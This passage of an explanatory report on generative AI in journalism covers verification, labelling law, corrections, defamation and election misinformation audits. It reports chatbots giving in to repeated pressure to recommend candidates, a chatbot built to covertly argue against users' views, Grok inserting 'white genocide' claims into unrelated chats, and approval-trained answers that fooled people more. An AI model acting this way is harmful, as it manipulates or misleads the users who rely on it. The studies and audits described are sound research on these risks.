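If a model summarises the Eastmere minutes badly, the editor can catch the errors by checking the summary against the minutes. Errors in ranking tips are harder to notice. Suppose the model ranks 50 tips and puts the resignation of the council's auditor 40th. The newsroom pursues the top ten and misses the story, but the next day's edition looks normal. The editor may learn of the mistake only if a rival runs the story.

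Models can still help reporters search records they would otherwise ignore. The Beacon, a non-profit newsroom in Kansas City, spent a year testing tools that search transcripts of public meetings and other records for story ideas, mainly from the Kansas and Missouri statehouses, according to Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI*. If nobody had time to read those transcripts, every good lead is a gain. A reporter can rule out a bad lead in a few minutes by checking the transcript.

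The risk is greater when the model's ranking replaces reading that someone used to do. A newsroom can estimate what it is missing by checking a random sample of what the model rejected. Suppose a model searches 200 transcripts and recommends ten, and six of those lead to stories. A reporter then reads 20 of the other 190, chosen at random, and finds one more story. At that rate, the 190 rejects contain nine or ten stories, so the model found only about 40% of the total. One find in 20 is weak evidence, compatible with anything from one missed story to nearly 50, but it is enough to show that the six successes are a poor guide to how many stories the model missed.

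Reading the missed story may also show why the model passed over it. A model trained on published news may favour items that resemble past news. A remark that the auditor "will not be continuing" looks routine to anyone who doesn't know that she had questioned the accounts. Rankings can also be politically biased, and swapping the parties' names in a set of tips tests for this, as it does for drafts.

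For these reasons, it is safer to let a model add to the list of possible stories than to let it remove any. A model can also suggest an order for the front page, but it is safer for an editor to choose the lead story, because no document shows whether the library matters more to Eastmere than the tax rise, and readers can hold an editor responsible for that choice.

At the three national newspapers, Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces for AI use in the summer of 2025, over six times the rate for news. Most of the writers flagged were guest contributors, while veteran columnists had rates close to zero. A politician who uses a model to help with the wording may still hold the view and be willing to defend it.

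When a model generates an opposing view by itself, no person is arguing for it. In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began placing AI-generated summaries of opposing views beside its opinion pieces. It soon removed them from a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, where the generated text had appeared to play down the Klan's racism. An editor can check such a summary for false statements, but has to use judgement to decide whether an opposing view exists, who holds it and whether it deserves space. If it does, the newsroom can ask someone who holds it to write the reply.

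## Verifying, labelling and correcting generated text

Whoever approves a generated draft is responsible for every statement in it. Checking each claim against an outside source works better than reading the draft for anything that sounds wrong, because invented details read as smoothly as real ones.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose a model drafts this sentence, which contains at least six claims: "After angry residents packed the chamber, the Eastmere council rejected the budget by eight votes to four, the first it had turned down since 2009."

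| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Residents packed the chamber | Someone who was there, or the video |
| They were angry | What they said at the meeting |
| The council rejected the budget | The minutes |
| The vote was eight to four | The minutes or the recording |
| The crowd influenced the vote (implied by "After") | The councillors' stated reasons |
| The council rejected a budget in 2009 and none since | The minutes for each year |

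The full procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, including those it only implies.
2. Mark the risky ones, which are mostly names, numbers, dates, quotations and causes, and check them first.
3. Trace each claim to a primary source, such as the minutes, a court file or the person quoted. A link in the draft needs the same checks as a chatbot's citation.
4. Look for omissions.
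5. Record who checked each claim, against what, and when.

Causes need checking because a single word can assert one. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to its study of chatbots, classifies the errors its journalists found and gives examples. In one, ChatGPT attributed stock market swings in spring 2025 to an escalating tariff dispute, but the Canadian evaluator pointed out that the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April had caused them.

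Another common error is to misstate the scope of a fact. ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity wrote that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he spent four of them as prime minister. One of its sources said, loosely, that he had ruled for 25 years.

A list of claims can't show what a draft leaves out, so in the fourth step the reviewer goes back to the source documents and notes anything readers need that the draft lacks. The EBU toolkit's criteria for a good answer include accuracy, context, a clear line between fact and opinion, and sources that readers can check. A reviewer can check accuracy and sourcing claim by claim, but has to read the whole text to judge whether it gives enough context and keeps fact and opinion separate. Under the toolkit, an answer should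 also convey the right level of certainty. If the council's treasurer estimated the deficit, the report shouldn't present the estimate as a final figure.

The record can be a spreadsheet with one row per claim. It shows which claims nobody checked, and it helps the newsroom find out what went wrong if an error is published. It should also identify the version the reviewer approved, because a model asked to polish the text afterwards can add new errors.

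If each claim takes two minutes to check, checking a report with 30 claims takes an hour, which may be longer than a reporter would have taken to write it.

### What a review achieves

A low error rate per claim still adds up over an article. If each of $n$ claims has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors, the chance that at least one error remains is

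$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If a generated text makes 30 claims and 3% of such claims are wrong, the chance of at least one error before review is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. That error rate is within the range Forum AI measured for chatbots' answers about news. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors cuts the rate per claim to 0.6% and the chance of an error in print to about 17%. To get that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 94% of errors.

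A second review helps, but how much depends on whether it catches different errors from the first.

| Review | Errors left per claim | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 60% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 0.6% | 17% |
| A second, independent reviewer who also catches 80% | 0.12% | 4% |
| A second reviewer who can't see half of what the first one missed, and catches 80% of the rest | 0.36% | 10% |

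The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that a reviewer is equally likely to catch any of them. But real errors cluster. If a model retrieves last year's budget report by mistake, the vote, the deficit and the finance director's name may all be wrong.

Suppose one draft in ten relies on a bad source and has an error rate of 21% per claim, while the other nine have a rate of 1%. The average rate is still 3%, but only about 33% of drafts contain an error, compared with 60% when every draft has a 3% rate. The bad drafts contain about six errors each. Even after a review that catches 80% of errors, a bad draft has a 72% chance of being published with at least one error.

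So the errors a reviewer finds are evidence about the rest of the text. In this example, a draft in which the reviewer finds two or more errors has about an 82% chance of being one of the bad ones. Correcting only those errors and publishing the draft would be a mistake. The newsroom should find out what the errors have in common and check every claim that came from the same place, or start again from the primary source.

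### How well people catch errors

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and probably too high for someone in a hurry. CNET said expert editors had reviewed its AI-written articles, yet more than half of them needed corrections.

Experiments also suggest that convincing text makes checking harder. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages. The answers came from a model before and after post-training that rewards answers people approve of. The training made the answers no more likely to be right, but people accepted the wrong ones more often. The participants weren't professional fact-checkers and had little time, though sub-editors on deadline may be similarly rushed.

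The material a reviewer reads alongside a claim also matters. In another 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check claims using either passages retrieved from Wikipedia or explanations from ChatGPT. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. People given explanations worked faster, but relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain why a draft is correct runs the same risk, so it is better to open the source first.

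A newsroom can measure its own catch rate by planting errors in drafts that it will not publish. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, and the chance of an error remaining among 30 claims rises from 17% to about 24%. Because the sample is small, this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a committee's vote reported as the council's, because catching an obvious error like a misspelt capital city reveals little about how well reviewers catch subtler ones.

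### Automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker follows similar steps. A model splits the text into claims, looks for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. The verdict's reliability depends mostly on whether someone has supplied the right source. Xu and colleagues used a model to compare claims with cited pages, and people nearly always agreed with it. Forum AI's grader, which had to find its own evidence, matched experts only moderately well.

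This suggests giving an automated checker the minutes and asking it to list the claims in the draft that the minutes don't support, rather than asking it whether the draft is true. The checker can verify the vote count from the minutes but not the claim that the deficit is the town's largest ever, which it should report as unsupported instead of guessing.

A checker can raise more false alarms than correct flags, because most claims are true. If a set of 30 claims contains 0.9 errors on average, a checker that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the true claims will produce about 0.7 correct flags and 1.5 false ones. About two in three flags are then wrong, and an editor who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a correct one. An editor who reads only the flagged claims also leaves about 28 of the 30 unread.

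Tan and colleagues found that the writing model and the checking model can share an error even if they come from different companies. Web search doesn't remove this danger, because if several sites have copied the misprinted Eastmere deficit, both models may find those copies and give the figure as $40 million. A checker from another company that works from the budget papers is less likely to repeat the mistake. Automated checking is useful as an extra step before a person checks the draft, but not as a replacement for that person.

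### What a label tells readers

Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers almost never disclosed the use of AI in articles that a detector had flagged. Some regulators now expect more. Impress, one of Britain's press regulators, says in its guidance, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that publishers should attribute or label generated news content appropriately. It also requires its members to have a person review every use of AI that leads to published journalism.

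In an American survey experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated, even though they didn't judge the articles any less accurate or fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi traced it to participants' assumption that AI had written the headlines entirely on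 its own.

A bare "AI-generated" label makes readers doubt accurate and inaccurate text alike, without helping them tell the two apart. This gives newsrooms an incentive not to disclose their use of AI, and careful newsrooms lose the most by disclosing it. A more informative note describes what the tool did and what a person checked: "An AI tool drafted this report from the council's minutes. Our local government editor checked it against the minutes and the recording." Links to both let readers check the report themselves. The note is worth publishing only if it is true of that article, so a standard footer on every page wouldn't work.

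### The European Union's rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

A late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed a different duty in the same article, to mark generated output in a form that machines can detect, for companies whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed. The amendment gave publishers no extra time to label their articles.

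The label rule has a large exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) require someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. If a model makes a substantive change after an editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

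The Commission gives an example that could come from Eastmere, in which a newspaper's website shows an AI-generated summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision. The website must label the summary unless someone has reviewed it, even though a person wrote and checked the article itself. Text behind a paywall isn't exempt, because it can still reach a large number of unrelated readers.

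This rule doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, because the summary isn't published. The rule is harder to apply to the system Apple used to rewrite news alerts on individual phones, because each summary had few readers even though the service as a whole had millions.

Media companies that sign the voluntary code may rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards to meet the conditions, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The publisher, rather than the individual journalist, carries the duty, even when a freelancer operates the AI system on its behalf and under its control, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Publishers that do need a label can use an optional EU icon, which the European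 Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers in three variants.

Most generated text in well-run European newspapers will carry no label, because an editor will have reviewed it. When an article has no label, readers can therefore infer at best that someone checked it, not that a person wrote it. But the exception does give publishers a reason to check generated text, and the claim record described above would be good evidence that they had.

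### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026. The bill would require a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI had "substantially" created. Earlier versions also required human oversight of AI systems and gave journalists some job protection, but the final bill covers only labelling, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

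The bill was still awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul on 1 October, and no report of a signature or veto had appeared by early December. Its wording might change even if she signs it. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Hochul approved at least five other bills in November in return for changes that lawmakers will pass next year.

The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues against the bill. The state's attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and ask a court to stop publication, but the bill doesn't define "substantially", so an editor can't tell whether a machine translation or summary needs a label. Small newsrooms would have the most trouble paying for legal advice and might label everything or stop using the tools. The piece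 also argues that the law would violate the constitutional protection of editorial decisions.

Its only exemption is for content eligible for copyright registration. Under federal guidance, work containing generated material qualifies if it reflects enough human authorship, which officials decide case by case. A reporter could therefore rewrite a generated draft heavily without checking any of it and publish it in New York with no label, while an editor who verified every claim but left the wording alone might still need one. The European test is more relevant to a reader who wants to know whether a text is reliable.

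In November Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. Hochul objected that the bill covered artistic and expressive content as well as factual answers and might violate free-speech protections, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The news bill is narrower, so this veto is weak evidence of whether she will sign it.

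### Correcting an article, and correcting a chatbot

When a newspaper finds an error in an article, it corrects the text and adds a dated note saying what was wrong. A useful note gives the correct fact and explains how the error arose: "An earlier version of this report gave the town's deficit as $40 million. It is $4 million. An AI tool took the figure from another newspaper's report, and we did not check it against the budget papers." Replacing the number without a note would leave anyone who had already quoted it unaware of the mistake.

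The newsroom should then correct the error everywhere it appeared, including the headline, social media posts and newsletters, and tell partners who republished the story. Chatbots can retrieve any uncorrected copies left online, and future models can learn from them. The newsroom should also check other recent work from the same tool, since CNET found most of its errors only when it audited the whole series.

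A chatbot's answer has no single published version to correct. The program composes it for one person, and another user who asks the same question may get different wording or a different fact. The developer can't append a note to the answer or easily tell everyone who read a similar one. Someone harmed by an answer may never see it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, learned of false statements in Google's AI results only after customers cancelled contracts and told the company why, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

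Complaining about a false answer doesn't necessarily get it corrected. Two German publishers sent Google a formal legal warning about an AI Overview that linked them to fraud. A search on 10 February 2026, after the warning, still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*. A developer can block particular statements or remove a bad page from the search results, but the model may repeat the falsehood when the question is worded differently.

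Anyone who finds a damaging answer should save the prompt, the full answer, its links, the date and the name of the product. A newsroom that reports on one needs the same record, because the answer may be impossible to reproduce later.

### Defamation by generated text

American defamation law generally requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. To prove fault, a private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

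The developer won the first major American ruling on a chatbot. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It falsely described the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Riehl established that this was wrong and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. It also found that Walters had failed to show negligence or actual malice and had suffered no damages.

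A case would be stronger if a reader believed the answer or the plaintiff lost money. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 over the false claim that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River's cancelled contracts are the sort of harm that Walters couldn't show. By early December 2026, no court had reported a decision on Google's liability.

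Public figures who sue for defamation must still prove actual malice, which is hard when no person chose the words. On 24 July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but doesn't make Google liable. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses a "sensational" theory of malice in the case, in which the chatbot's own output allegedly incriminated Google. Such output would be poor evidence on its own, because a model can make up an account of what a company knew. Google's internal records, or complaints it had received and ignored, would be much better evidence.

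On 28 May 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for the AI Overviews about the two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. When users searched for either publisher's name with the word "scam", the summary said the company was known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with other firms, as *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains.

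Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summary was a self-contained statement with no indication that its content was unreliable, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but Google's similar argument failed in Munich. The two countries' laws differ, and so do the facts of the cases. In Georgia, Riehl was a journalist who had seen ChatGPT's warnings and could check its answer against the lawsuit. The Munich court was considering ordinary people who read a confident summary at the top of a search page. Walters also wanted damages for a single conversation, whereas the publishers in Munich wanted an order to stop a statement that kept appearing.

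None of these defendants was a news organisation that had printed a model's output as its own reporting. A newspaper that did so would have a weaker defence than OpenAI had. Under American law, repeating someone else's defamatory statement generally counts as publishing it, and a newspaper presents its articles as fact. If the chatbot had displayed a warning to check important information, a plaintiff could cite it to argue that the newspaper was negligent.

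## Judging the harm when errors reach the public

ChatGPT's false story about Mark Walters reached one reader, who checked it and didn't publish it. Google's false statement about Wolf River Electric reached customers who, according to the company, cancelled their contracts because of it. Both accusations were serious, but they did very different amounts of harm. The harm from an error depends on how many people see it, whether they believe it, what they do as a result, and whether others repeat it. Surveys measure fairly well how many people get news from chatbots, but researchers know much less about what those people then believe and do.

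### Who sees the errors

About 10% of people now use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a global survey. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Most of the growth came from southern and eastern Europe and parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Press Gazette reports that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. In August 2025, 9% of American adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did, according to the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

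Chatbot use for news is highest among young people (17% of the youngest group, compared with 5% of the oldest) and people who follow the news intensively (18%). Intensive news followers may be better able to notice a mistake, because they have often seen the same story elsewhere.

These figures leave out the summaries that appear above search results. Google's AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, but that number covers all subjects, not just news. The Reuters Institute found that Google's British site shows links to original reporting instead of a summary when people search for the latest news. It does show summaries for background questions about the same stories, so readers are more likely to see an error about how a war began than about what happened in it this morning.

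An error is easier to catch if the reader opens the source. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Among those users, a little under half said they often click through. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true share is probably lower. More than half of users would therefore usually miss a mismatch between an answer and its source.

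A third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. A wrong answer can change how they read every later report from that source.

### What it takes to change someone's mind

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how easily a chatbot changes people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

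The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Accuracy seemed to matter less than the number of claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that claims persuade whether or not they are true. Thirteen averages are weak evidence for this, since nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims. But the result gives editors a reason to distrust long, fact-filled answers, which are more convincing than short ones and can contain more errors.

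Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had American voters use it for a month, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

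| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Range consistent with the data | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The one-point shift could be chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect. Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Rarity isn't the only reason, though, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive mentions as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded.

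In both experiments, an open, sustained argument shifted people's views, but the shift may mostly fade. Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points straight after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain.

In news, a loaded phrase in an answer about something else will probably change few opinions. The risk is greater when someone asks about a disputed story and keeps asking, and follow-up questions are the most common use of chatbots for news. But few people have that conversation with a chatbot instructed to win an argument. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues more closely resembles a slanted explainer. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced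 way. The favourable version moved opinion about half as far, in standard deviations, as the open argument about basic income did, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

Neither study tested plain factual errors. People have their own reasons for supporting or opposing a policy, which they can use to resist an argument. Someone who asks what time the polls close usually knows nothing that would contradict a wrong answer, so experiments on opinions may understate how readily people accept a wrong time.

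### Wrong answers about voting

A conversation with a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they think. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional canvasser. When people made a new decision about donating some four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect.

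Elections are the clearest case of errors in news leading to harmful actions. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered voters' questions before the November 2026 midterms. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

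In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. So more than half of the faulty answers contained mistakes that were unlikely to keep anyone from voting.

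Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an account of the story NPR published on 2 November. This is worse than giving a deadline that is too early, because a voter who relies on it may miss the chance to register.

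Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected some answers through Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

OpenAI's complaint concerned a different test, in which NPR's reporters posed as a liberal and a conservative New York voter and pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave both voters lists of candidates. OpenAI said the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable for candidate lists, since Anthropic found requests for voting advice in only about 0.01% of its American conversations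 in late September. But it doesn't apply to the wrong deadlines, because those came up in answers to ordinary questions.

Other audits used different questions and got different results. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, judged in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found answers about when, where and how to vote to be accurate about 92% to 95% of the time.

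The most favourable result came from a repeat test of two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, described in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the error rate had fallen to zero. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and a list that leaves out a candidate can mislead a voter even if it contains no false statement. Answers linked to the state's election website less than 40% of the time, although the report advises voters to use chatbots alongside official information, not in place of it.

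None of these audits tracked what voters went on to do, but the figures allow a rough estimate of how many people were at risk. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about one adult in 210, or more than a million people, would have received a misleading answer.

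The number who lost their vote must be far smaller. Many of the 8% asked about something else, some checked the answer, and some already knew the rules or never meant to vote. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, also did better than average. But some people asked several questions, and each was another chance to get a wrong answer.

In IFPG's study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These responses don't mislead anyone, but they leave voters without information they need, such as a deadline.

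### Who loses trust

When an AI summary misreports a named outlet, readers may blame the outlet. The BBC complained about Apple's false alert for this reason. In the BBC's audience research from October 2025, people in Britain blamed news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI summaries. But people's predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence. A proper test would show two groups the same faulty summary, include the outlet's name for only one group, and compare how much each group trusted the outlet afterwards.

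A field experiment gives better evidence on a related question, whether worry about AI falsehoods drives people towards news they trust. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche*. But their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% in the following days, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of the subscribers among them.

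The participants already read a respected newspaper, so we can't tell from the experiment whether alarm about AI would win over people who read none. The experiment also concerned fakes in general, and an error that carries the newspaper's name might have the opposite effect, because it makes the trusted source look unreliable too.

Trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. Only 37% of people trust most news most of the time, and trust fell in 29 of 48 markets this year, according to the University of Oxford. Nothing in the survey links that fall to AI. Trust in news from chatbots is lower, at 20%. It is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't, so the people most likely to see a chatbot's errors are more likely than others to trust its answers.

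The chatbot's reputation can suffer too. In the experiment on covert persuasion, participants rated the arguing chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Developers thus have a commercial reason to avoid slant that users can detect, but less reason to worry about errors that users never discover.

### How errors come back as sources

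If a newspaper publishes an error generated by a language model, a chatbot may later find the article and repeat the error, citing the newspaper. The claim then has a respectable source, although no reporter confirmed it.

In an early case, in March 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told users that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. James Vincent reported in *The Verge* that Bing's source was a news article about a tweet in which Bard had made the same false claim. Bard had taken the claim from a joke on an internet forum. The article was about Bard's mistake, but Bing cited it as evidence that Bard had been shut down.

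Reference sites can also supply AI-generated errors. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. One answer, about the historian Richard Evans, repeated details that the newspaper had already debunked.

Such loops existed long before chatbots. In February 2009 an anonymous user added an invented first name, Wilhelm, to the German Wikipedia's article on the politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. News outlets copied it, and Wikipedia's contributors then cited a news report as proof that the name was real. Chatbots make the loop easier to complete because they can pick up a new page and repeat its claims to many people without anyone deciding to copy them.

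Local newspapers may be the weakest point. In IFPG's study, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations in chatbots' answers, compared with 10.8% from national outlets. When the question repeated an attack on a candidate, the local share rose to 31%. Smaller papers also publish more AI-generated text than large ones, so errors in that text can easily reach chatbots' answers about local politics.

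These loops can mislead an editor who counts sources. Suppose a chatbot, a blog and a regional news site all put Eastmere's deficit at $40 million. The editor can sort the reports by date and check what the earliest one relied on. If the local paper misprinted the figure, the chatbot took it from the paper and the blog took it from the chatbot, then all three reports come from one mistake.

### Compared with search engines and human reporters

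People who stop using chatbots will get their information elsewhere, so a fair measure of harm compares chatbots with what people would use instead. People asking about foreign propaganda may be better off with a chatbot than with a search engine. In NPR's August test, chatbots left fewer falsehoods unchallenged than search engines did, though AI summaries left more. For a question about a registration deadline, the alternative is the election office's own page, and a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is a worse source.

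People wrote most of the faulty articles in the study of American newspapers. Generated articles were about eight times as likely as human-written ones to contain a false or unsupported claim, but they were far less common. At the study's rates, 1,000 articles would include about 21 faulty generated ones and 45 faulty human-written ones. The generated share of faulty articles would rise quickly if newspapers published more generated text without checking it better.

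Human errors are also less likely to occur everywhere at once. If one reporter misreads a budget, others may still read it correctly, but a fault in a chatbot can affect everyone who uses it. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place. If a chatbot gave everyone who asked the same wrong deadline, the error would be much harder to spot because the answer would look ordinary.

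### Which error to correct first

Suppose that at noon on election day the Eastmere newsroom finds three errors in generated text it has published. An article with 20,000 readers gives a councillor's age as 52 when she is 53. An alert that 600 people opened gives the closing time for the polls as eight instead of seven. A candidate profile that 50 people have read includes a made-up fraud conviction.

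The wrong age has reached the most people but will harm almost nobody, so an ordinary correction is enough. The wrong poll closing time is the most urgent error. If 5% of the people who opened the alert plan to vote after seven and don't check the time, 30 people will lose their vote, and a correction after seven will be too late to help them. The newsroom should send a new alert to the same people at once, because those who read the first one may not return to the web page.

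Few people have read the false claim that the candidate has a conviction, but it could lose the candidate votes today and damage their reputation afterwards. One reader with a large following could spread it to thousands. While one editor sends the alert, another should take the profile down, publish a correction stating plainly that the candidate has no such conviction, and contact the candidate and any site that has republished the profile.
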